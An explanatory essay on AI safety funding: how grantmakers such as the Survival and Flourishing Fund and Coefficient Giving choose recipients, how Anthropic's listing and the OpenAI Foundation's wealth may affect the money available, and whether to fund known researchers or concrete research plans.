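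Worthy applicants were scarce in 2021, so a group mostly had to persuade one recommender that supporting it was better than doing nothing. By 2025 there was more competition, so a weak first impression probably hurt a group's chances more.

The published lists of recommenders show that they come from a small circle. Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, who lead MIRI, were both recommenders in the 2025 round, which recommended $1.6 million for MIRI. Only $46,000 of that came from the Main Track, where they served. The 2021 rules barred recommenders from directing money to any group with which they had a conflict of interest, and nothing here suggests that either of them broke a rule. But recommenders can get to know one another over several months of meetings, which an unknown applicant can't easily do.

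The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) says its recommenders change every round. Three of the nine it named in 2025, Mowshowitz, Irene Solaiman and Nell Watson, also appear in its *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024). That is a fair amount of turnover, but it doesn't show whether the new recommenders have different contacts from the previous ones.

Nirit Weiss-Blatt objects more broadly to the field's dependence on so few donors, above all Coefficient. The UK government's Alignment Project is one of a few alternatives to private philanthropy, but UK AISI lists Schmidt Sciences and Anthropic among the project's backers, so it isn't wholly separate from the rest of the field.

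### How the funders answer

Scott Alexander, a recommender in 2024, challenged Coefficient's claim that it had too few staff to give its money away. He named five groups, including METR and Palisade Research, that he thought could each use another $10 million, and pointed out that SFF's temporary recommenders directed millions after a month or two of work.

Coefficient's staff replied that a group can be good and still have less use for the next dollar than other groups. Some organisations want to depend less on Coefficient, and others have only recently become able to use more money. Staff also admitted that some groups were waiting for a review that nobody had time to do. This supports part of the complaint, because a group waiting for review may go without money however good its work is.

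The best argument for personal references is that someone who has worked with an applicant knows whether that person finishes projects and admits mistakes, which a written proposal rarely shows. But references tend to favour people who have worked for somebody the funder knows. An applicant from an unfamiliar country or university may have equally good references from people whose judgement the funder can't assess.

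Funders also worry about grants that do harm. A venture fund that backs a bad company usually loses only its own money, whereas a safety grant could speed up dangerous research or discredit a cause. SFF's method makes harmful grants harder to prevent, since one enthusiast can support a project that the others consider harmful. In 2021, recommenders dropped some projects after colleagues raised concerns about harm. A recommender's veto could only keep a grant off the public list. The recommenders unanimously gave up this power, which Mowshowitz would otherwise have felt obliged to use against one organisation.

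The risk of harm justifies checking every potential grantee carefully, and knowing the people involved is a poor substitute for those checks. Open Philanthropy knew OpenAI's people unusually well when it recommended its 2017 grant to the nonprofit, but OpenAI announced a for-profit arm two years later.

Funders also offer small grants to people without a reputation. The $1 million round on grantmaking.ai could fund 20 to 200 projects. SFF is running theme rounds for work it has seldom supported, but these cover climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement, so they offer little to an unknown AI safety researcher.

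The sums are tiny compared with the $1 billion or more that Coefficient expects to commit in 2026. But if a small first grant attracts other donors, as the random Kickstarter donations did, its importance depends on how many recipients later win large grants.

### What data would settle it?

Funders could answer much of this criticism by publishing anonymised records of all applications, including rejected ones. Each record would need to show how much the applicant requested and received, whether any decision-maker knew the applicant or had a referral, and how long reviewers spent on the application. SFF's published lists name the grant recipients, but three of the twelve recommenders in 2025 were anonymous and speculators may be too, so outsiders can't trace the connections themselves.

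The next step would be to follow insiders and outsiders who only just won a grant. Comparing all the winners would be misleading, because a few brilliant insiders could hide many mediocre ones. Suppose independent experts later judge 50% of the outsiders' projects valuable but only 30% of the insiders', without knowing which group each project belongs to. Funders would then seem to be holding outsiders to a higher standard, and could do more good by shifting some money towards them. Similar success rates would suggest that familiarity was helping funders choose sensibly.

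If rejected applicants who found money elsewhere did as well as those who narrowly won grants, the funders were turning away good work. SFF's simulations with extra money already identify some near misses, though most of the groups they identify did receive a smaller grant.

A funder could also run an experiment like the ones on scientific papers. Half the recommenders would start by rating applications without names, using a short account of what each applicant had done, while the other half would see everything. Specialists would still recognise some of the projects, and a clear result might take several rounds because there are so few applications. The main drawback would be the time needed to remove the names, which is small for funders that give away millions of dollars.

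## Will fortunes made in AI close the gap?

AI fortunes could multiply the money available for AI safety several times over, but they won't close the gap. Under the best-known projection, AI wealth would add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. Even if all of that went to AI safety, it would equal about a seventh of what investors put into American AI companies in 2025. Most of it will go to other causes, and many of the donors can't sell their shares yet.

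### Anthropic has listed and OpenAI has not

A stock market listing matters to charities because it lets a company's founders and staff sell their shares for cash. Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), the offering raised $81.3 billion at $83 a share, and six technology companies bought another $26 billion of shares privately. The offer price valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, counting shares it has promised but not yet issued.

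Very little of this money went to future donors. Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* reports that existing shareholders sold only 23.65 million of the 980 million shares, for just under $2 billion. Anthropic sold the rest and kept the proceeds. Its staff and founders can sell their own shares only in stages:

- Staff could sell 10% of their shares on the first day and can sell another 35% after the first quarterly results.
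- After that, most staff must use a trading plan that fixes the number of shares, the price and the date in advance. Many will have to wait 60 days between making a plan and selling.
- Most other restrictions end within 180 days of the listing, in May 2027.
- The co-founders, and anyone with more than 0.5% of the company, may have to wait until November 2027 to sell most of their shares.

Many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, an Associated Press report published by KSL.

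OpenAI is further from going public. Wehner (2026) reported in *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* that the company had filed confidentially for a listing in June 2026 but had not decided when to go ahead. Its president, Greg Brockman, has since said it will be ready in 2027, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*.

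### What Anthropic's founders and staff have promised

Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, which was worth $112 billion at the offer price. About half the staff have joined a scheme in which the company matches the shares they pledge to charity. Anthropic adds three shares for each one pledged by longer-serving employees and one for each pledged by newer employees. It has also committed 5% of its shares to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, which it controls.

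TechCrunch estimated that the fund, the employees' pledges and the matching shares could bring charities up to $156 billion. UA.News' *Anthropic IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* gives the parts of the estimate, at about $95 a share:

$80 billion (fund) + $23 billion (employees) + $53 billion (matching) = $156 billion

At the $83 offer price, the total would be about $136 billion. Adding the co-founders' $112 billion gives roughly $250 billion, assuming their gifts aren't already in the employees' figure. Anthropic itself estimates that about 20% of its shares will serve the public good, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic commits 5 percent of its stock*. That would be $300 billion, so $250 billion is at least roughly right.

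Nobody knows how much of this will go to AI safety. The Public Benefit Fund's first commitment was $200 million to study AI's effects on workers, and Anthropic has said it might also make large donations to traditional nonprofits or pay groups of people directly. The Treasury Secretary says at least one co-founder plans to give to Trump Accounts, a US savings programme for children. TechCrunch's interviews suggest that the employees' money will mostly go to AI safety research and groups linked to effective altruism, but many of the effective altruism groups work on global health or animal welfare.

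The amount the donors have already paid is even harder to establish. Press reports give precise values for the pledges but no total for completed gifts. Anthropic itself recently gave $50 million to the city of San Francisco, but that was not an AI safety grant.

A completed gift may also take years to reach a working charity. Donors can put shares into a donor-advised fund, an account that gives them a tax deduction immediately and lets them recommend grants later. The family foundation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave $126 million in grants in 2024. Observer reports that about $82 million of that went to a donor-advised fund whose public filings don't show where his money ends up.

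### The OpenAI Foundation and the labs' own grants

The OpenAI Foundation already owns its shares, so it doesn't have to wait for anyone to honour a pledge. It received 26% of OpenAI when the company restructured in October 2025, and it still controls the company. A tax filing that the New York Times obtained values the Foundation's shares and rights to buy more at about $167 billion at the end of 2025. That makes it the richest charity in the United States, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026).

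The OpenAI Foundation has so far given away very little of its wealth. It granted about $41 million in 2025, or 0.025% of its assets at the end of the year. Its giving then rose sharply, and by early December 2026 it had approved $1 billion in eight months and paid out several hundred million. According to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026), it has promised $25 billion in total for health and "AI resilience", the programme that includes AI safety. It hasn't said how it will divide the money, so safety groups must compete with people working on vaccines and children's apps.

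The Foundation's wealth also depends heavily on one company. OpenAI was recently seeking money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, down from an earlier target of $1.4 trillion, according to Denar.mk's *„OpenAI“ очекува годинава да потроши 45 милијарди долари*. If the Foundation still owned 26%, that drop would cut the value of its stake by $39 billion, about 70 times the total of all outside grants for AI safety in 2025.

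Labs also make grants themselves, but these are usually much smaller. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 for safety research on open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. One suggested project is to find safeguards that survive when someone retrains a model to remove them. The grants are credits for the lab's own product, Tinker, so they can pay for an experiment that a university researcher couldn't otherwise afford, but not for the researcher's salary.

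### What $40 billion a year would change

Alexander Berger, chief executive of Coefficient Giving, based the $40 billion projection on a model by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe. Ransohoff estimated in May 2026 that the Anthropic and OpenAI listings would create $370 billion of new philanthropic assets. If donors spent 10% of that each year, they would give away $37 billion. In Smith's (2026) interview, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, Berger rounded this to "$40-ish billion" and compared it to four or five Gates Foundations. He didn't estimate how much would go to AI safety.

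The $370 billion figure now looks plausible. Anthropic's pledges and the OpenAI Foundation's assets are together worth more than $400 billion on paper, even though OpenAI hasn't gone public.

The 10% spending rate is much more doubtful. The OpenAI Foundation's $1 billion in eight months works out to about 0.9% of its assets a year. At that rate, $370 billion would produce only $3.3 billion a year for all causes. The Foundation is still hiring and will probably speed up, but 10% would be fast even for committed donors. Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz's giving in fiscal 2025 came to about 6% of the roughly $10 billion in their foundation, Good Ventures.

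Some people expect the new donors to give their money away faster. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told the Associated Press that few technology executives had "actually managed to empty the safe", but he thinks AI's dangers and promise should make this group give more urgently. Someone who expects AI to transform the world within five years has little reason to set up a foundation meant to last a century.

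The table assumes that donors spend $37 billion a year. It adds AI safety's share of that money to the $0.56 billion of outside grants in 2025 and compares the total with that year's $285.9 billion of private investment in American AI companies.

| Share going to AI safety | New safety money per year | Investment per dollar of safety grants |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $515 |
| 5% | $1.9 billion | $119 |
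| 10% | $3.7 billion | $67 |
| 25% | $9.3 billion | $29 |
| All of it | $37 billion | $8 |

A 10% share would give AI safety nearly eight times as much money as it had in 2025. But that increase overstates how much the gap would close, because investment has grown too. Anthropic's listing and private share sale alone raised $107.3 billion, more than a third of all the investment in the table.

### How much does safety research depend on AI shares?

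Safety groups could become richer but less independent. Stan argues that independent scrutiny of AI is turning into a "derivative" of the labs' valuations, meaning that its funding rises and falls with them. That could bias what safety groups say about the labs and leave those groups short of money if valuations crash.

Redwood Research shows how complicated the first problem can be. While it was investigating OpenAI's agents, its funding came largely from Coefficient, whose main donors, Tuna and Moskovitz, had invested early in Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival. A damaging report about OpenAI could therefore have helped Anthropic.

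The couple no longer seem to own those shares personally. Their spokesperson told the New York Times that they moved their Anthropic stake to a nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting from it. That addresses the most obvious conflict of interest, but the spokesperson didn't name the nonprofit, so outsiders can't check whether it kept the shares. If it did, a rise in Anthropic's value would still give it more to spend on causes the couple may care about.

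None of this shows that Redwood's findings were biased, and OpenAI itself chose Redwood for the job. Berger told Smith that groups like Redwood "clearly would not exist" without philanthropy. He has an interest in saying so, but it is hard to name a funder that had no connection to an AI company and would have paid for Redwood. The simplest remedy is for investigators to disclose their funders' holdings alongside their findings.

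A crash could do more damage than a conflict of interest. Suppose a safety group gets 60% of its income from people who own AI shares. The shares lose 80% of their value, and these donors cut their giving by the same proportion:

60% × 80% = 48%

The group loses almost half of its income. If it has saved a year's spending, it can cover the shortfall for about two years. If it has no savings, it will have to lay off staff very quickly.

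The real loss could be smaller. Donors who sell early and buy ordinary investments would be protected from a later fall, and a foundation can keep making grants from its reserves. But Anthropic's founders can't sell most of their shares for a year, and the donors who could replace them might lose money in the same crash. Even Moskovitz's fortune came from shares in Facebook, a company that now spends heavily on AI. Something similar happened in 2022, when FTX collapsed and safety groups lost grants they had been promised.

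An 80% fall is only an example, but Anthropic's shares have already been volatile. They opened at $111.50 and closed the next day at $88.30, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026). The founders' pledge was worth about $150 billion at the opening price and $119 billion a day later. A fall in demand could hurt the company badly because it has committed to spending about $895 billion. Large sales by donors could push the price down further, because only about 6% of the company's shares were available to trade after the listing.

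A crash could make the funding gap look smaller. If investment fell by 80% and safety grants by 48%, the ratio would drop from 515 to 1 to about 200 to 1, even though safety groups would have much less money.

### Who would receive the money?

The writer Anton Leicht expects the new money for AI policy to go mainly to a few established organisations. He argues in *The Flood* that only a handful of groups in Washington have experienced political staff, contacts in Congress and well-regarded super PACs (committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections). He expects donors who want quick results to choose those groups, which will then gain influence and a longer track record that help them raise even more.

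Leicht worries that these groups have all committed to the same political strategy. He cites their reaction to the Great American AI Act, a draft bill that would have set national safety rules for frontier AI but overridden many state laws. Prominent safety groups opposed it, and one ran advertisements against a sponsor, Representative Lori Trahan. Leicht thinks this will discourage other politicians from proposing compromises. He would rather donors built a range of groups that could work with both parties and disagree with one another.

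He admits he liked the bill, and the groups may have been right to wait for a better one. But his argument about crowding doesn't depend on the bill's merits. Even if the current strategy is sensible, committing nearly all the money to it is risky.

80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* warns that much of the new money could take years to give away because there are too few grantmakers. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, estimates that only 30 to 60 people worldwide choose AI safety grants. Coefficient, which supplied about 72% of those grants in 2025, expects a new recruit to direct roughly $30 million a year. At that rate, the field would need about 120 grantmakers to give away $3.7 billion in a year. 80,000 Hours gets most of its funding from Coefficient, which is recruiting grantmakers, but the arithmetic supports the warning. Busy grantmakers will be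 tempted to make larger grants to groups they already know.

Crowding should do less harm in research than in politics, because research groups can test rival ideas and all publish what they find, whereas political groups that support opposite bills can cancel each other out. Research can also use more money without adding many new organisations, since existing teams can buy computing power. But a few large groups could hire most of the experienced researchers, and the whole field could end up pursuing their ideas.

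New donors could also give AI safety organisations many more funders to approach. Anthropic has about 5,300 employees, and about half have joined the donation scheme. If one in ten of those gave to AI safety, the field would gain about 265 new donors. On TechCrunch's estimate, the average participant's pledge would be worth nearly $29 million with Anthropic's matching shares, about as much as all of FAR.AI's funders committed to it in 2025. A few early employees probably account for much of that average, but even a tenth of it could support a small research group for years. Many of these donors also build AI models, so they can judge a technical proposal without relying on the applicant's reputation.

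But 265 donors who work for the same company may not decide independently. They have the same colleagues, may hire the same advisers, and own shares that could lose value if a safety group persuaded a government to halt AI development. Some may let Coefficient decide for them. It directed more than $200 million in 2025 from donors other than Tuna and Moskovitz, according to Tuna's interview with Stanford PACS, the university's centre on philanthropy. Berger has said he doesn't expect Coefficient to be overwhelmingly dominant. How dominant it becomes will depend partly on whether the new donors can find other people they trust to choose grants.

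## Should funding follow a concrete approach or a known name?

A concrete approach here means a research plan specific enough that an outside expert can judge it and a result can count against it. A funder who can get a good technical review of a project has little reason to care how well known its founder is, but without such a review, the founder's reputation may be the best evidence available. The dispute over whether to follow names or approaches is therefore mostly about how well each indicates a project's quality. Even a funder who knows which project is best should rarely give it nearly all the money.

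### The case for names

A founder's reputation is quick to check. Anyone can find out in an afternoon what David Silver built at DeepMind, but assessing a research programme like MIRI's can take weeks. A founder's colleagues may also know things that no proposal shows, such as whether the founder admits it when an experiment fails.

Researchers also change their plans, often for good reasons. In 1980 the geneticist Mario Capecchi asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to fund three projects. The reviewers liked two of them but thought the third, an attempt to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells, had almost no chance of working. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) recounts that the NIH gave him the grant and urged him to drop the third project. He put almost all his effort into it anyway, and in 2007 he shared a Nobel Prize for the work that followed.

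Capecchi is an extreme case, and we rarely hear about scientists who ignored similar advice and failed. But scientists often change their plans. Nintil, a blog that reviews research on science funding, reports that 7 of 21 winners of a generous NIH award ended up studying something other than what they had proposed.

Unlike a plan, a founder's fame helps with hiring and can bring access to government, as when Canada's AI minister offered to back Yoshua Bengio's LawZero. But access doesn't guarantee results. In a transcript from Brookings (2026), Senator Mark Kelly recalls a Senate session with about 20 people, including Sam Altman, Bill Gates, Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk. He said they each spoke for about five minutes, then everyone left and "nothing happened."

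### The case for concrete approaches

Other people can check whether a concrete approach works. Suppose a group claims that its method catches 90% of a model's deceptive answers. Another lab can try the method on a new model, find that it catches 55%, and tell the funder. No experiment can count against the claim that someone is a genius, so a funder who gives money on that basis may keep giving for a long time.

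Fame for building AI may also be little evidence that someone can make it safe. Ilya Sutskever's work on AlexNet and the GPT models is excellent evidence that he can build a very capable system, but much weaker evidence that he could tell if a system more intelligent than him was deceiving him, because nobody has yet had to do that. A model that performs badly embarrasses its developers within days, but a mistake about long-term safety may not show for years, so a researcher can become famous in AI without anyone having tested their judgement about its dangers.

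Choosing by name also sends money where it has already gone. In *Projects, People and Processes*, Karnofsky (2017), who then ran Open Philanthropy, preferred to fund people but warned against choosing them for "general impressiveness". He argued that funders who do this end up supporting people who already have influence and fields that are already popular.

Judging people can introduce other biases too. Men were 4 percentage points more likely than women to win a grant when reviewers judged the quality of the researcher, according to Athena's Angels' *357 mannen hebben 4 procentpunt meer kans op subsidie dan vrouwen*. That gap is a reason to look closely at how the reviewers judged quality, though it doesn't prove on its own that they were unfair.

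Funding concrete plans also has a weakness, because applicants learn what reviewers want to read. Karnofsky thinks clear criteria let applicants "game the system", and that in a competitive field they may soon have to. A very precise plan can also address a problem that hardly matters.

### Two noisy measurements

The disagreement becomes clearer if a founder's reputation and a technical review are both treated as measurements of the same thing, the value of the project. Both contain errors. If the errors are independent, the best way to combine the two measurements is to weight each by its precision:

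precision = 1 ÷ (typical error)²

best estimate = (reputation score × its precision + review score × its precision) ÷ (sum of the two precisions)

The typical error is the standard deviation, a common measure of how far a measurement tends to be from the truth. The formula squares it, so a measurement with twice the typical error gets a quarter of the weight.

Suppose a project scores 80 out of 100 on its founder's reputation, with a typical error of 20 points, but only 40 in a technical review. The best estimate depends on how good the review is:

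| Quality of the review | Weight on the name | Weight on the review | Best estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor (typical error of 40 points) | 80% | 20% | 72 |
| Average (20 points) | 50% | 50% | 60 |
| Good (5 points) | 6% | 94% | 42 |

The founder is equally famous in every row, but the project looks very promising after a hurried review of the research and mediocre after a thorough one. So an investor who funds the founder after a quick look and a grantmaker who turns the same founder down after a careful review could both be using the formula correctly.

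A fuller calculation would also include what projects of this kind are usually worth, which would pull all three estimates towards the average. The formula can't correct a measurement that is consistently too high. If fame makes everyone overrate a founder by 15 points, the funder has to subtract those points before using the formula.

The formula is most misleading when the measurements aren't independent. Suppose ten people each rate a founder, with a typical error of 20 points. If they judge independently, the average of their ratings has a typical error of about 6 points. But if they mostly rely on the founder's reputation, so that their errors have a correlation of 0.8, the average has a typical error of about 18 points, which is only slightly better than a single rating.

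Technical reviewers, like the public, can be swayed by a founder's name. If they raise their scores because of it, the scores will match the founder's reputation even if both are wrong, and a funder who takes the match as confirmation will be counting the reputation twice.

### How much more should the better project get?

Knowing which project is better doesn't settle how to divide the money, because the next dollar usually does less good the more a project already has. A common way to represent this is to assume that a project's value grows with the logarithm of its money, so that each doubling of the budget adds the same amount of value:

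value = merit × ln(money)

value of the next dollar = merit ÷ money

The best split makes the next dollar equally valuable to every project, as in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's calculations. Here, that means funding each project in proportion to its merit. If one project has a merit of 4 and another has a merit of 1, a funder with $10 million should give $8 million to the first and $2 million to the second.

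A project four times as valuable as another should get four times the money. If it had a hundred times as much, say $10 million against $100,000, another dollar would do 25 times as much good at the project with less money.

This rule applies to a funder who wants the same thing from both projects, such as a donor who wants to reduce the risks of AI. It doesn't mean an investor should split money between a lab and a safety group, since only the lab can repay the investor.

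The rule fails when a project has a large fixed cost. If the better project, A, must spend $9 million on computing before it can produce anything, the $8 million it would get under the proportional split would be wasted. The table compares ways of dividing $10 million between A and the cheaper project, B. Each project's value is merit × ln(1 + money left after fixed costs, in millions), so a project with no money has a value of zero.

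| Split | Value if A's computing costs $9 million | Value if it costs $9.5 million |
|---|---|---|
| $8 million to A, $2 million to B | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Everything to A | 2.8 | 1.6 |
| Everything to B | 2.4 | 2.4 |

The best choice is to give A everything if the fixed cost is $9 million, but nothing if it is $9.5 million. Dividing money very unevenly can therefore make sense when research needs a lot of computing, and small budget errors can matter as much as the quality of the idea. Funders can make these all-or-nothing choices less common by buying computing that several groups share.

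### What happened when funders backed people

Azoulay and colleagues compared two ways of funding American biologists. The NIH typically pays for a specific project whose results the scientist promises in advance. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) chooses "people, not projects". It supports its scientists for five years at a time, usually renews the appointment at least once, gives them detailed feedback and lets them change direction.

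The study compared 69 HHMI scientists with 348 others who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers, adjusting for differences in their earlier work. By its preferred estimate, an HHMI appointment led scientists to publish 39% more papers overall and 97% more among the most cited 1%. They also published 35% more flops, meaning papers that did worse than any they had written before the appointment. The additional flops suggest that the scientists took more risks, and would be harder to explain if HHMI had simply picked people who were going to do well anyway.

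The study's main weakness is that HHMI didn't choose its scientists at random. Nintil points out that they already had 2.28 times as many top papers as the comparison group before their appointments, and 2.65 times as many by the end of their careers. The statistical model meant to make the groups comparable explained only 16% of the variation in who got an appointment, and HHMI's interviewers may have noticed qualities that don't appear in the data. A simpler statistical method also reduces the estimated increase in top papers from 97% to 43%.

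HHMI scientists didn't publish more papers per dollar than NIH grantees. HHMI also combined several things that might help, including long grants, freedom and good advice. An AI safety funder who copied only its practice of choosing people, and gave them one-year grants, might get none of the benefit.

The NIH's own award for exceptional people, the Director's Pioneer Award, had similar results. According to Nintil, outside experts rated its winners' best work well above that of similar scientists with ordinary grants. But the same money spent on ordinary grants would have produced about twice as many publications. And 80% of the unsuccessful applicants still pursued their ideas at least in part, so the award may have made less difference than its winners' achievements suggest.

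These programmes are some evidence for giving proven researchers time and freedom, especially if a few great discoveries matter more than many ordinary ones. They are hardly evidence for funding people because they are famous, because HHMI's judges looked for an important paper that didn't have the scientist's former supervisor as a co-author.

### Betting on hits

In 2016 Open Philanthropy argued for "hits-based giving", which means making many grants that will probably fail in the hope that a few will succeed enormously. It was open to projects that were more than 90% likely to fail if the expected benefit was large enough.

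The Rockefeller Foundation paid for research that led to the Green Revolution in farming, and Katharine McCormick was reportedly the only funder of crucial early work on the contraceptive pill. Neither funder could have shown in advance that the work was likely to succeed.

Open Philanthropy concluded that it should sometimes ignore rules that sound sensible. It would not require strong evidence, defer to experts or expect to justify every grant convincingly in writing. It was also willing to make grants that its staff's friends supported and few outsiders found interesting. To limit the danger, staff had to disclose their relationships to decision-makers and seek out the best arguments against a grant.

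Some of this seems to justify funding insiders, which critics of AI safety funding have complained about, but it gives little support to funding famous people. Open Philanthropy's ideal grant went to a person with "an unusual perspective and approach that few others appreciate". If everyone admires a founder, other funders will probably pay, so a grant will change less.

The harder problem is telling from failures whether the strategy is bad. If each grant has a 10% chance of a hit, ten grants in a row will all fail 35% of the time, so ten failures prove little. Thirty failures in a row would happen only 4% of the time and should make a funder suspicious. If the chance of a hit is 1%, it takes about 300 failures to learn as much. Coefficient Giving's AI and catastrophic risk funds published 226 grants in 2025 alone, so outsiders could learn a lot from its record if it published a forecast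 with each grant. A post called *How many hits does hits-based giving get* offered $1,500 for a study of the question.

Anyone doing such a study would also have to decide what counts as a hit. OpenAI became enormously important, as Open Philanthropy had thought it might when it recommended the 2017 grant, but that doesn't show that the grant made AI safer. Open Philanthropy acknowledged that it had chosen its historical examples for the size of their effects, not for whether those effects were good.

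Karnofsky later described his 50/40/10 rule, a compromise between trusting people and checking projects. Open Philanthropy's leaders wanted to understand and feel excited about at least half of the grants a staff member recommended. For another 40%, they wanted to see how they might be excited about the grant if they knew more. They would accept the last 10% on trust, as long as the possible harm was manageable.

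The rule makes good use of the leaders' scarce time, because they can use the grants they understand to judge how far to trust the person on the ones they don't. It can still fail if someone judges ordinary projects well but strange ones badly.

### Problems that funders can't see

A funder who insists on a concrete approach may neglect the problems that are hardest to explain. Wei Dai (2025) goes further in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, arguing that solving an easily understood problem could do harm.

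Dai calls a safety problem "legible" if company leaders and policymakers can understand it, and assumes that they are unlikely to release an AI system while such a problem is obviously unsolved. An illegible problem is one they overlook or don't grasp, so they may release the system anyway. If researchers solve a legible problem, the release comes sooner, leaving less time to solve the illegible ones. Dai concludes that making an illegible problem understandable is almost as good as solving it. Illegible problems also get too little money, because researchers and funders are likely to miss them.

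One example Dai gives in *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* is that AI systems may need to be good at philosophy to avoid disastrous philosophical mistakes once they are more capable than people. Another is that very advanced AI may coordinate so well that wealth and power become concentrated.

The weakest assumption is that leaders will wait. Several people who replied to Dai doubted it, and one pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, called itself "MechaHitler". If companies release systems regardless of the problems that remain, solving a legible problem is useful and doesn't bring the release forward. Dai also describes the researcher Paul Christiano's objection that people may have to solve a legible problem first to learn how to solve a less legible one. For example, making today's models follow instructions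 could be practice for controlling much more capable ones.

Dai's point about neglect doesn't depend on whether leaders wait. Funders can hardly ask for proposals on a problem they haven't noticed, and reviewers will mark down a plan to solve something they don't think is a problem. But neglect is a poor argument for funding famous names, because a famous researcher's worries already get attention.

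An obscure problem can still have a concrete approach. A researcher who fears that AI systems will make philosophical mistakes could propose to collect 200 arguments with known errors and measure how often models accept them. Reviewers could judge that plan even if they doubted the problem was important. A funder could reserve a small part of its budget for such work and ask applicants for a first step that would make the problem visible to others.

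### What would improve the choice

Hiding names in the first round of review would stop reviewers from copying the founder's reputation, but it may also make them less accurate, since a good record is useful information. Suppose seeing names reduces reviewers' typical error from 20 points to 15, but gives that error a correlation of 0.8 with the error in the reputation, which is typically 20 points. If a funder then combines the review with the reputation, the typical error is about 15 points with names shown and about 14 with names hidden. The anonymous review leads to a slightly better decision, even though it is less accurate by itself, because the funder counts the reputation only once. If the correlation were only 0.3, showing the names would be better. Reviewers would need to see the names in a second round anyway, because some plans, such as Discovery Loop's, depend on who carries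 them out.

Paying experts to review proposals would make the reviews more accurate. If two reviewers' scores had a correlation of only 0.38, as at the computer science conference, the average score of five reviewers would still have a correlation of about 0.75 with the average of another five. Five reviewers each spending 40 hours at $150 an hour would cost $30,000, which is 3% of a $1 million grant but 60% of a $50,000 grant.

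The main loss may be the research those experts would otherwise have done. Agreeing on which research directions are promising could save them some time. In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) asked specialists about priorities in AI reliability and security, partly because uncertainty about which directions to pursue was holding the field back. Survey results can't show whether a particular proposal is good, though, and they may favour whatever is fashionable.

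Staged grants let a funder spend a little on each project to learn more before funding it in full. Suppose a funder has $50 million, each project costs $5 million, and one project in five is good. Funding ten projects in full would support two good ones on average. The funder could instead give 25 projects $500,000 each and continue with those that pass an early test. If four of the five good projects and four of the 20 bad ones pass, the funder could fully fund all eight for a total of $48.5 million, including the initial 25 grants, and support four good projects instead of two.

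Staged grants work only if early results show whether a project is likely to succeed. Azoulay and colleagues found that HHMI's scientists began to do better than the comparison group only four or five years after their appointment. Nintil discusses a mathematical model in which the best strategy is to fund many projects and stop the unpromising ones early, but objects that researchers propose what they expect to get funded, so they won't propose slow projects if they know the funder stops them. Staged grants therefore suit a new way of testing AI models better than deep theory.

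With prizes, funders don't have to predict which research will succeed, and an unknown student who solves the problem gets the same money as a Turing Award winner would. Matheny, testifying to Congress for the research institute RAND, recommended prizes for AI safety research because they pay only for results and spare researchers from writing applications.

But prizes pay only after a project succeeds, so somebody has to fund the attempt first. A team that spends $400,000 on a 10% chance of winning $5 million can expect to win $500,000 on average, but it has a 90% chance of losing everything it spent. Unknown researchers usually can't take risks that a rich lab can, so prizes could end up favouring people who already have money. Prizes also require a result that judges can recognise, which rules out most illegible problems.

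A partial lottery would help most with applicants who are too similar to rank. The funder rejects the bad applications, accepts the outstanding ones and draws lots among the rest. Nintil's *Fund people, not projects IV* gives the usual case for lotteries, which is that success is hard and expensive to predict. But it finds that review does substantially better than chance, especially at identifying the most important work, so drawing lots among all applicants would throw away useful information.

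Lotteries also help a funder find out what its money achieved, which may be more valuable than the time they save. If chance decides who gets a grant, the funder can later compare the winners with the losers. Small grants are the best place to try this, because there are more of them and a bad draw wastes little money. The funder would still have to remove dangerous projects before the draw.

A funder choosing among hundreds of requests for $50,000 could use anonymous review and a lottery. For a $20 million grant, hiring experts costs very little compared with the money at stake, and the founder's record is also worth examining carefully.

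### Making the total bigger

Under the same logarithmic assumption, increasing total funding can do as much good as dividing it better. In the earlier example, one project had $10 million and the other $100,000, although the ideal split was four to one. Increasing both budgets by 54% would do as much good as correcting the split. Funding for AI safety could grow by much more than that if governments paid for it.

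In March 2026 RAND published an analysis of whether the United States could justify spending $10 billion on research to make AI safe and trustworthy. Society Speaks' *Feitscontrole van een groot nationaal onderzoeks- en ontwikkelingsinvestering in betrouwbaarheid, veiligheid* (2026), an online discussion of the analysis, describes its method as break-even analysis under a range of assumptions about AI's risks, benefits and costs. The method turns the usual question around. Instead of estimating how much good a programme would do, it asks how much good the programme would have to do to be worth its cost:

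required fall in the chance of a disaster = cost of the programme ÷ loss from the disaster

If an AI disaster would cost $1 trillion, a $10 billion programme would break even by making it 1 percentage point less likely. For a disaster costing $10 trillion, 0.1 points would be enough. People who disagree about how likely a disaster is may still agree that $10 billion of research could reduce the risk by that much.

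That is a good argument for spending something, but it is less helpful for deciding how much to spend or on what. If the assumed disaster is large enough, almost any programme will break even. If the disaster would cost $100 trillion, the $10 billion programme needs to reduce the risk by only 0.01 percentage points, and nobody could tell whether it had. Breaking even also shows only that a programme is better than nothing, and the same $10 billion might do more good elsewhere.

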